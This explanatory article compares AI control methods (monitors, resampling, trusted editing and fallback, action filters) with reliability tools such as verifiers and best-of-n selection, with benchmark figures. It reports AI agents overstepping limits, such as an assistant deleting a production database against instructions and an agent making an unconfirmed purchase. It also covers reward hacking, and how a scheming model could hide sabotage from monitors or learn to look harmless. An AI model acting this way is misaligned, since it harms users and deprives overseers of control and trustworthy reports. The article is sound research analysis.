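# Dual use of AI control methods: monitors, resampling and trusted editing as ways to make agents more reliable

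## Control methods, reliability methods and the question of dual use

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that designs safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the AI system is trying to defeat them. Many of these safeguards are similar to tools that engineers build to make AI systems complete ordinary work correctly more often. For example, a check that stops a model from deliberately deleting a database also stops it from deleting one by mistake. This similarity raises the question of dual use, because safety work may also make AI systems more capable or more widely used. Researchers call an unintended advance of this kind a capability externality.

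Most of the work concerns agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them act. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, builds its test agents by combining a model with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages the interaction (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model proposes an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks its next action, until the task is finished or the budget of time and text runs out. Control methods and reliability methods intervene at the same points in this loop: before an action runs, after an output appears, and wherever the scaffold decides which model takes the next step.

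### Hostile models and honest mistakes

In control research, an untrusted model is a capable model that might act against its overseers, so they check its work. A trusted model is usually weaker, and the overseers judge it unlikely to act against them. The critical essay *The Case Against AI Control Research* quotes the control agenda's own definition, under which developers need measures that prevent unacceptable outcomes "even if the AIs are misaligned and intentionally try to subvert those safety measures". This standard applies even if nobody has shown that a given model is hostile.

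Research on reliability is mainly concerned with mistakes an agent makes unintentionally. Reliability is how consistently an agent completes tasks correctly and without damage, not just whether it can do so once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides it into four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Consistency means getting the same result on repeated runs. Robustness means performing steadily when a tool fails or a user rewords the instruction. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. Safety, which the paper defines narrowly, means that damage is limited when something goes wrong.

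Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so an agent can be perfectly consistent and useless. They also keep safety out of their overall average, because good behaviour 99% of the time would hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes most failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. For agents that act on outside systems or retain memory, it adds recoverability and governability to the properties to measure.

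Rabanser and colleagues limit their study to natural variation and incidental faults, and they leave out adversarial attacks. Control research begins roughly at that limit. Suppose an agent makes a serious error on 10% of its tasks and a check catches 90% of serious errors. If the errors are unintentional, they occur regardless of what the check can detect, and about 1% of tasks end with an undetected serious error. If the agent chooses its errors, they may be concentrated among the kinds the check misses, and the undetected rate can rise towards 10%. An engineer studying reliability can therefore measure an average over ordinary tasks, but a control researcher has to estimate the worst case.

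In practice the two concerns still overlap a good deal. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Anyone deploying these agents would want to block both actions whatever the model's intentions. *The Case Against AI Control Research* holds that control deals exclusively with intentional deception. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, replied in a comment on the essay that control would cover some other failures as a special case. He seems to be right about actions that do visible damage. His answer helps less with the essay's main concern, AI-written research that looks fine but is wrong, because a monitor designed to detect danger may be of little use for checking correctness.

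### The methods and their counterparts

Five control methods matter most for the comparison. A monitor is a model or program that reads an agent's actions, outputs or reasoning and scores them for danger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed another agent's actions and flagged any pursuit of a second task alongside the assigned one. An action filter is a monitor that runs before an action and can block it. Resampling draws further outputs from the same model for the same step or task, which overseers can compare with a suspicious output or use in its place. In trusted editing, a trusted model corrects an untrusted model's suspicious output before anyone uses it. In trusted fallback, also called defer-to-trusted, a trusted model replaces the untrusted one on a suspicious step.

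| Control method | Engineering counterpart | How the counterpart works | What the control version does differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Verifier | A model or program scores whether work is correct; a critic is a verifier that may also explain what is wrong | Scores danger, whether or not the work is correct |
| Resampling | Best-of-n | The system draws n attempts and keeps the one a verifier scores highest | Looks for a safe output, even if another would do the task better |
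| Trusted editing | Critique loop | A model criticises an output and the same or another model revises it | Aims to remove possible sabotage, and relies on a trusted editor |
| Trusted fallback | Cascade | A cheap model works first and hard cases pass to a stronger one | Passes suspicious cases to a model that is usually weaker |
| Action filter | Guardrail | A commercial or open-source check limits what an agent may read, say or do | Should hold against a model that is trying to get past it |

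Some of these pairs are closer than others. A monitor and a verifier can run on nearly the same software but ask the scoring model different questions. Resampling and best-of-n both draw several outputs but use them differently. Trusted fallback and a cascade both hand work from one model to another, but they share little else because the work usually moves in opposite directions.

### What reliability is worth

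A company that gives a task to an agent pays for the attempt, for someone to check whether it worked, and for repairs if it did not. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, an article on OpenAI's internal figures for autumn 2026, reports that agents frequently need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. The attempts have also become expensive. OpenAI estimated that the median researcher was spending $2,400 a day on coding agents by October.

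METR's time horizons quantify the difference between an agent that sometimes succeeds and one that usually does. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes skilled people, mostly by timing them. It runs the agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success. Both measure how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone.

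The forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reproduces a December 2025 statement in which METR gave the model, then Anthropic's newest, the longest 50% horizon it had published. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older competitor. The record at 50% therefore brought no improvement at 80%, the success rate a customer would more likely want.

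The curve behind these figures has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The two published points for Opus 4.5 imply a b of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The same curve reaches 90% at about 7 minutes and 99% at about 7 seconds. These two values are extrapolations and deserve little trust as measurements, but they give a rough sense of how quickly the usable task length shrinks as the required reliability rises. METR reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on choices of method.

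Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This statistical objection to METR's scale does not remove the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons, because that gap covers almost exactly the harder stretch.

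An overall success rate of 50% also averages over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Making several attempts and choosing the best one (best-of-n) is likely to help only on the tasks with mixed results, and only if there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

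Small errors also compound over a long task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from an error, completes a hundred-step task in 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task in 90% of attempts. The original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributed the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. If that is right, a method that catches and repairs errors during a task can let an agent complete longer tasks, and most people would call that agent more capable.

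Rabanser and colleagues found across 15 models and two benchmarks that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This is compatible with METR's finding because the two studies measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from the success rate, while METR measures whether an agent gets to the end of a long task. Agents can therefore make fewer fatal errors while their users remain unsure which runs will fail.

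The December 2025 figures are now out of date, as is the set of tasks behind them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which increased the 50% estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology commentator Ramez Naam puts that model's 80% horizon at about four hours, though accounts of the exact figure differ. So within half a year the 80% horizon had nearly reached Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

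METR changed its tests again in November 2026. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

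Figures from inside companies suggest that the gap between occasional and dependable success remains in daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put unaided success at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure would be lower if he had not raised it to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. These are company data interpreted by a critic of fast forecasts, and the tasks differ from METR's, but the figures do not suggest that dependable agents have become common.

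### Three routes from control to capability

A control method could advance AI capabilities in three ways. It could improve outputs, let agents run with less supervision, or make it possible to use a model that its developer would otherwise hold back. The cases that follow test all three.

A control method's effect on output quality is the easiest to measure. Researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the method and compare success rates. A monitor built to detect sabotage might also catch bugs, or a second sample might replace a step that was going to fail. But control methods can also lower success rates, because a filter that blocks harmless actions leaves tasks unfinished and a weaker model may do worse on the steps it takes over.

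Reducing supervision can be very valuable even if an agent's success rate doesn't change. When a person has to approve each command, the agent can work only as fast as that person responds. A filter that could safely handle routine approvals would let the same person run several agents, or leave one running overnight. The model would be no better, and its score on a benchmark of task success would stay the same, but people would spend less time supervising it and companies would become willing to delegate more kinds of work.

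Whether control leads to the release of a model that would otherwise be held back depends on what developers would do without control. A proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, could make the link between control and release explicit. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he wants laboratories to agree on capability limits that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Under such a rule, research that produced better monitors would also help laboratories move on to more capable models.

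One reader of *The Case Against AI Control Research* raised the related objection that developers would use techniques for getting useful research out of AI systems at least as much to speed up the building of superintelligence as to make it safe. One reply was that this is a general argument against anything that widens developers' options, which does not make it wrong. Another was that getting honest work out of a scheming model advances capabilities research only to the extent that the model would otherwise have sabotaged it. That seems correct, but it assumes the developer would have used the model anyway. If fear of sabotage would have kept the model out of use, control makes all of its useful work available, including its work on capabilities. A method can therefore lower the quality of individual steps, as handing them to a weaker model may, and still add a great deal of capability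 if it makes a developer willing to deploy the stronger model for everything else.

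## Choosing the best of several attempts with a trained critic

How much best-of-n raises an agent's success rate depends on coverage and selection. Coverage is the fraction of tasks on which at least one attempt is correct. Selection means picking a correct attempt from the set. The success rate usually falls short of coverage because nobody knows in advance which attempts are correct.

Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, generated ten candidate fixes for each of the 500 real GitHub issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. At least one candidate was correct for 69.8% of issues, but a random pick was correct only 45.8% of the time. Their best selection method ran the candidates against tests the model had written, kept the three that passed the most, and had the model write more tests to distinguish between those three. This method chose a correct fix for 57.4% of issues,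 about halfway between random and perfect selection. Selection accounted for under 6% of the roughly $2,300 they spent on running models.

### The OpenHands critic of 2025

*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes how OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, applied a trained critic to the same benchmark in April 2025. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted each problem several times. OpenHands set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to 1.0 so that the attempts would differ. It then discarded any patch (a proposed code change) that broke existing behaviour or failed a test reproducing the reported fault. The final answer was the remaining patch that the critic scored highest.

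OpenHands built the critic from Qwen 2.5 Coder Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and added an output layer that predicts a number. The training examples were agent runs on SWE-Gym, a separate collection of coding tasks, so that the critic would not see the benchmark's problems in advance. A run earned a final reward of 1 if its patch passed all the unit tests and 0 otherwise. OpenHands then worked backwards from this reward to compute a target r_t for each step t, using the rule r_t = γ·r_{t+1} with γ = 0.99. A step taken 50 steps before the end of a successful run has a target of about 0.61, and every step of a failed run has a target of 0.

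The critic's training targets depend only on whether the run succeeded and how far the step was from the end. According to OpenHands, training on these targets helps the critic learn which actions contributed to the outcome. But the targets don't distinguish a useful step from a wasted one, so if the critic can tell them apart, it has to learn this by comparing many runs.

The agent solved 60.6% of the problems with one attempt and 66.4% with five, a difference of 29 problems out of 500. OpenHands expected the result to take first place on the public leaderboard. Some of the gain may have come from the tests that removed bad patches before the final choice, rather than from the critic.

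SWE-bench Verified has since been discredited as a measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10% in *SWE-bench Verified*, and it rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. OpenHands' *AI Coding Benchmarks Explained* now lists the benchmark's contamination risk as high. The 2025 scores are therefore mainly of historical interest. Contamination has less effect on a comparison between a critic and random choice, because both choose from the same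 attempts.

### Learning from the code that users keep

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no hidden set of tests to check whether an agent succeeded. Wang, Chen and colleagues used records of real work with OpenHands for a new critic, released in March 2026 and described in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request until the agent declared itself finished. For about 4% of segments, they could measure code survival, the fraction of the segment's lines that remained in the final merged code. For 6%, they knew whether the project had merged the pull request, the set of changes submitted for review.

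To make use of the remaining segments, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model label each one for 24 features, such as whether the agent misunderstood the request, skipped tests or, where the user had replied, was asked to undo the work. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict both the labels and code survival. The critic scores a segment in about one second, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

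The best version had an AUC of 0.69 on real sessions kept out of training. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A critic trained only on benchmark runs scored 0.45. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives this gap as the reason for training on real sessions. The gap is also some evidence against the hope in the 2025 announcement that a critic trained on enough data would generalise beyond SWE-bench, though the benchmark-trained critic here was much smaller than the 2025 one.

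Wang and colleagues also tested selection on SWE-bench Verified, using four attempts per problem from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. Their main result covers only the 148 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed, since the choice makes no difference on the rest. On these problems the critic's pick was correct 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random pick. An appendix gives 77.8% and 73.2%, apparently for all 500 problems. This is consistent with the main result, since a gain of 15.9 points on 30% of the problems is a gain of nearly 5 points overall.

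Mixing attempts from two models may have inflated the critic's measured gain. When it chose among four attempts by a single model, it beat a random pick by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Much of the larger gain on mixed attempts may therefore have come from favouring the stronger model, and a developer could get that part by using only that model.

The critic also seemed to save computation. With early stopping, the system makes up to eight attempts and accepts the first one that the critic scores above a threshold. Wang and colleagues report that this gained 17.7 points over random selection with an average of 1.35 attempts. The gain is hard to interpret because the benchmark-trained critic gained 12.9 points under the same procedure, even though its picks from the full set of eight were 12.3 points worse than random.

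### Verifiers that need no training

A developer can also use an existing language model as the verifier, usually by asking it to score each attempt. But models often give the same score to attempts of different quality. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary model judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of its comparisons on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

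Their method, released in July 2026, reads the probability the model assigns to each possible score and takes the average. If the model gives a 60% probability to a score of 15 and 40% to a score of 16, the result is 15.4 instead of 15. The full formula is

R = (1/CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) · φ(v_g)

where p(v_g) is the probability of score level g and φ(v_g) is that level's numerical value. The sums run over C criteria, K repeated evaluations and G score levels. For coding agents, Kwok and colleagues used 20 levels, eight repetitions and three criteria: whether the attempt met the specification, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of errors.

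The scores are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and used to compare pairs of attempts. The probability that attempt i is better than attempt j is 1/(1 + e^−(R_i − R_j)). Comparing every pair among 20 attempts takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce this by ranking the attempts roughly and then comparing each one only with a few leaders, which takes 74 comparisons with three leaders.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier choosing among five GPT-5.5 attempts per task, the success rate on Terminal-Bench V2 rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier chose among one attempt from each of three models. The models averaged 76.1% on their own, and the best scored 76.8%. Choosing among their attempts raised the success rate to 78.2%, 1.4 points above the best model alone.

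Gemini 2.5 Flash is older and weaker than GPT-5.5, so the Terminal-Bench experiment resembles the AI control setup where a weaker trusted model checks a stronger one. The resemblance is limited because the agents were trying to complete the tasks and were not trying to mislead the verifier.

Weak verifiers do much better in some subjects than in others. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models to choose among eight answers, including answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. Selection worked well in competition mathematics but barely helped in coding. They attribute part of the difference to less reliable training labels in coding, where unit tests sometimes pass faulty programs.

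The table compares these results. The last column shows what share of the gap between random choice and coverage each verifier closed, calculated from the published figures.

| Source | Test | Random choice | Verifier's choice | Coverage | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 10 attempts | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 148 mixed problems, 8 attempts | 57.9% | 73.8% | 100% | 38% |
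| Kwok and colleagues | Terminal-Bench V2, 5 attempts | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| Kwok and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 3 models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Toshniwal and colleagues | AIME 2025 mathematics, 8 attempts | 69.2% | 78.3% | 86.7% | 52% |
| Toshniwal and colleagues | LiveCodeBench coding, 8 attempts | 55.8% | 56.5% | 67.0% | 7% |

None of these verifiers closed more than half of the gap on coding and command-line tasks. More attempts raise coverage, but the verifier's errors limit how much of that increase a system can use.

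### Scores compared with evidence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) questioned in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* whether a verifier should rely on scores at all. They used LLM-as-a-Verifier, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the scoring model, to score 180 runs on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks that had mixed outcomes. Of the 180 scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the best and second-best scores on a task was 0.049, and on 14 tasks it was below 0.02.

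These gaps are very small, but they do not directly measure how well the scores separate good runs from bad ones, because the two top-scoring runs on a task may both be right or both be wrong. The range is also narrow partly because of the formula. R lies between 0 and 1, so the probability that one attempt beats another can only fall between 0.27 and 0.73. If the plotted scores are averages of these probabilities, as their range suggests, a gap of 0.049 is roughly three steps on a 20-level scale. The method chose a passing run on only 24 of the 36 tasks, which is stronger evidence of a weakness than the small gaps.

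Sun and colleagues' alternative gathers evidence about each run. One model derives a list of requirements from the task description, without seeing the agent's account of its work. Other models propose checks, run them on the files the agent left behind and review the results. A fixed program then turns this evidence into a verdict ranging from "refuted" to "verified". With the same underlying model, this system succeeded on 30 of the 36 tasks.

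Those figures probably overstate the advantage. LLM-as-a-Verifier's best published configuration, which uses a different model, succeeded on about 28 of the tasks. Sun and colleagues also counted a task as a success if any of the runs tied for first place had passed. That rule favours a system with only a few possible verdicts, which is likely to produce more ties than one with a continuous score. Gathering evidence is also slow. Tasks took about ten times as long when Sun and colleagues ran the verifier alongside a working agent.

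In one case, an agent had to find a faster way to calculate a property of a matrix, and its solution received full marks on the benchmark. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the solution violated the condition stated in the task. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the test without doing what the task requires. It may equally have been an ordinary mistake, though the agent kept the faulty code after it failed the agent's own stress test. A developer would want to reject the solution in either case, so such checking can serve both quality and safety without establishing the agent's intention.

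### Why the least suspicious attempt may not be the best

Resampling can also use a monitor's danger score to select the least suspicious attempt. This may reduce the risk of sabotage without making the work any better. Suppose an agent makes five attempts to repair a faulty login page. An attempt that changes only a comment looks harmless but leaves the fault in place. The correct repair may have to change the code that checks passwords, which a careful monitor would score as more suspicious.

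The benefit to quality depends on how closely the two scores are related. Let S be a safety score that is high when suspicion is low, and let Q be the quality of the work. Assume that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they are jointly normal with correlation r. The expected quality of an attempt with safety score s is then r·s. Choosing the highest of n safety scores therefore gives

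expected gain in quality = r · m_n

where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal values. For n = 5, m_n is 1.16. A correlation of 0.1 raises quality by 0.12 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.6 raises it by 0.70. Extra attempts do little to make up for a low correlation. With 32 attempts m_n is about 2.07, so r = 0.1 still gives a gain of only 0.21.

Both values of r are illustrative. Suppose an attempt succeeds whenever its quality is above average, so that half of all attempts succeed. Picking the safest of five then raises the success rate to about 55% if r = 0.1 and about 78% if r = 0.6. Coverage, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds, is 97%, so picking the safest closes roughly a fraction r of the gap between 50% and 97%. By this crude measure, most of the verifiers in the table behave as if r were between 0.25 and 0.5, although the conversion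 changes when success is rarer or more common. Those verifiers were built to judge correctness, so 0.6 is a generous assumption for a monitor that looks only for danger.

To measure r, researchers would have an agent with no instruction to cause harm attempt each of many tasks several times. A monitor would score every attempt for danger, and hidden tests or expert reviewers would grade its quality. The researchers should calculate the correlation within each task, because easy tasks may both look safer and succeed more often. Pooling the tasks would then make r look higher than it is among attempts at a single task, which is the value that matters for choosing between them.

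*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) offers a possible way to score the two properties separately. It grades code changes against criteria written for each task, and it grades integrity separately from whether the change does what the task required. Integrity covers collateral damage such as weakened tests, unrelated edits and altered dependencies. Comparing the two grades across several attempts at the same task would give an estimate of r for this kind of damage, but not for deliberate sabotage.

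Wang and colleagues' data hint that r may be low. One of their 24 features flags risky actions taken without permission, such as deleting a user's files or changing credentials. In real sessions, segments with this flag were 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than segments without it. The flag is rare, so this corresponds to a correlation between safety and success of only about −0.02. Segments with added functionality that nobody had asked for were also slightly more likely to succeed in real sessions. On benchmark tasks, by contrast, an incomplete implementation lowered the success rate by 21 points. These comparisons run across different tasks and rely on labels from a model, so they cannot establish the value of r, but they suggest that signs of danger and signs of poor work can be almost unrelated.

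By the same formula, choosing the attempt with the highest quality score raises the safety score by r · m_n, so an ordinary critic adds little protection when the correlation is low. Even this estimate may fail if the model is working against its overseers, because the model could choose harmful work that is otherwise of high quality.

### Using verifiers as training rewards

A verifier's score can also guide training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high rewards. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) found that a verifier that is good at selection can still be a bad source of rewards. They compared two verifiers that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When each supplied the rewards for training a coding agent, one produced steady improvement,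 while training with the other became unstable and eventually collapsed.

The better verifier had an AUC of 0.764, against 0.669 for the other. It was also better calibrated, meaning its scores were closer to the actual chances of success, with an average calibration error of 0.077 against 0.210. Shum and colleagues argue that these differences don't show up in selection, which depends only on which attempt scores highest. During training, the scores of the other attempts also matter, and an inflated score for a failed attempt teaches the model to repeat the failure. Both verifiers were small early versions, so the comparison shows that verifiers can perform similarly in selection but differently in training, but not how often this happens.

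The finished verifier improved training even where tests were available. Shum and colleagues gave each attempt 1 point if it resolved the issue, −0.5 if it was unfinished and 0 otherwise, and added the verifier's score of between 0 and 1. A model trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt, against 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. On Terminal-Bench, the scores were 32.5% with the verifier and 30.0% without it. Replacing the verifier with a poorly calibrated one cut the Terminal-Bench score to 15.0%.

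Kwok and colleagues' verifier also worked as a training reward. It helps most when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, because a pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from, while the verifier can still give higher scores to better reasoning. With the verifier, a model trained on competition mathematics reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps. On a simulated robot task, the verifier made training about 1.8 times as efficient and raised the final success rate from 69% to 76%.

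A simpler way to use a critic in training is to have it choose which past work a model should imitate. Using their 2026 critic this way, Wang and colleagues raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.6% to 47.8%. That is six more problems out of 500, too few to show a reliable effect. Choosing examples by actual code survival instead gave 50.4%.

Training may matter more for AI capabilities than selection, even when its immediate effect is smaller. Shum and colleagues' verifier raised the score of a different model, Qwen3-Coder-Max, from 67.0% to 74.6% by selecting among 32 attempts, but getting that gain requires running 32 attempts on every task. The three-point gain from training requires no extra attempts once training is over, and every user of the model receives it. A developer can also apply selection to the trained model.

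A danger score from a control monitor would probably make a poor reward for this purpose. If r is low, training on the score would mostly teach a model to look harmless. Wang and colleagues warn that relying on critic scores alone can encourage reward hacking, and a monitor that a model had learned to satisfy would also be less useful for safety. The techniques behind the scores transfer more easily. Kwok and colleagues' method takes its criteria as an input, so a control researcher could use it to rate danger. A better way of calibrating danger scores might also help a company calibrate its training rewards.

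## What repeated sampling cannot fix when the checker makes mistakes

A system can keep drawing attempts until a checker accepts one, rather than choosing the best of a fixed number. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, this should eventually succeed on any task that the model can do occasionally, because a failed attempt only uses computation. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, accuracy has an upper limit that no amount of computation can raise.

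### Where the ceiling comes from

Let p be the probability that a single attempt is right, t the rate at which the checker accepts right answers, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones (its false positive rate). On each attempt, the checker accepts a right answer with probability pt and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. It rejects the answer with probability R = 1 − pt − (1 − p)f, and the system then tries again.

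The system returns a right answer on attempt k if the checker rejected the previous k − 1 attempts and accepts a right answer now, which has probability R^(k−1) · pt. Adding this up over all possible values of k gives

accuracy = pt · (1 + R + R² + …) = pt / (1 − R) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the model is right 30% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or 81%, of accepted answers are right, however many attempts are allowed. With a limit of n attempts, the chance that the system returns a right answer is 81% × (1 − R^n), where R is the chance that the checker rejects an attempt, here 63%. The table shows the results for this checker and for three better ones.

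| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 73% | 80% | 81% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% | 88% | 90% |
| 1% | 30% | 82% | 95% | 98% |
| 0% | 30% | 83% | 97% | 100% |

With the weakest checker, going from ten attempts to an unlimited number gains one percentage point. At ten attempts, halving the checker's error rate gains eight points. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt would beat the weaker model paired with the weakest checker, no matter how many attempts the weaker model made.

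The formula is easier to interpret as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f, so the checker in the example improves the odds tenfold. These odds do not depend on the number of attempts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) describes the same limit as the verifier's precision, the proportion of accepted answers that are correct.

Rejecting right answers does less harm when f is close to zero, because the system can try again. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 defects in the checkers of a new software benchmark. Of these, 24 made a checker reject correct work and only two made one accept incorrect work. Defects that let incorrect work through are the kind that can limit resampling.

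### The experiments of 2024

Stroebl and colleagues tested their argument on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. Each exercise came with a few unit tests, which they used as the checker. They then ran the passing solutions against the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to see which were really correct. They used at least 200 solutions per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command family, all of which newer models have long since replaced.

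The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. The relationship was close to linear across model families, and many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. One incorrect program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

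Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the exercises less well and write fragile solutions that pass thin tests. That may be true, but the formula predicts much of the pattern without it, because even if t and f are the same for every model, a lower p means that a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong.

They also asked when a system should stop trying. A correct solution earned one point, an incorrect solution that passed the tests lost between zero and eight points, and finding no passing solution scored zero. Computation did not count against the score. With a four-point penalty for wrong answers, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. Across their experiments, the best limit was often below ten.

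Stopping early can help because exercises differ in difficulty. A model usually solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so the exercises that remain are mostly hard ones, where wrong answers are more common. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified example based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of exercises are easy and the model gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests accept every right answer and a quarter of wrong ones. By these figures, 16% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average.

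The finding that it is best to stop before ten attempts depends heavily on the penalty for a wrong answer. If there is no penalty, there is no reason to stop. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong answers also rose much more slowly with the number of attempts than for other models, and the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They used tests written by people and left open whether tests written by a language model would do better or worse.

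*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted, a larger share were wrong when the model had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem. This can happen because even a low error rate matters when few attempts pass. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers and only one attempt in 50 passes, about half of the passing answers are wrong. This matters for training too, because developers often collect training examples by sampling until an answer passes.

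### A small model with eight attempts

A small model can still gain a lot from selection if the selector is good enough. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano attempt each problem in SWE-bench Verified eight times. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the problems, and at least one of the eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. The attempts chosen by their selector solved 76.4%.

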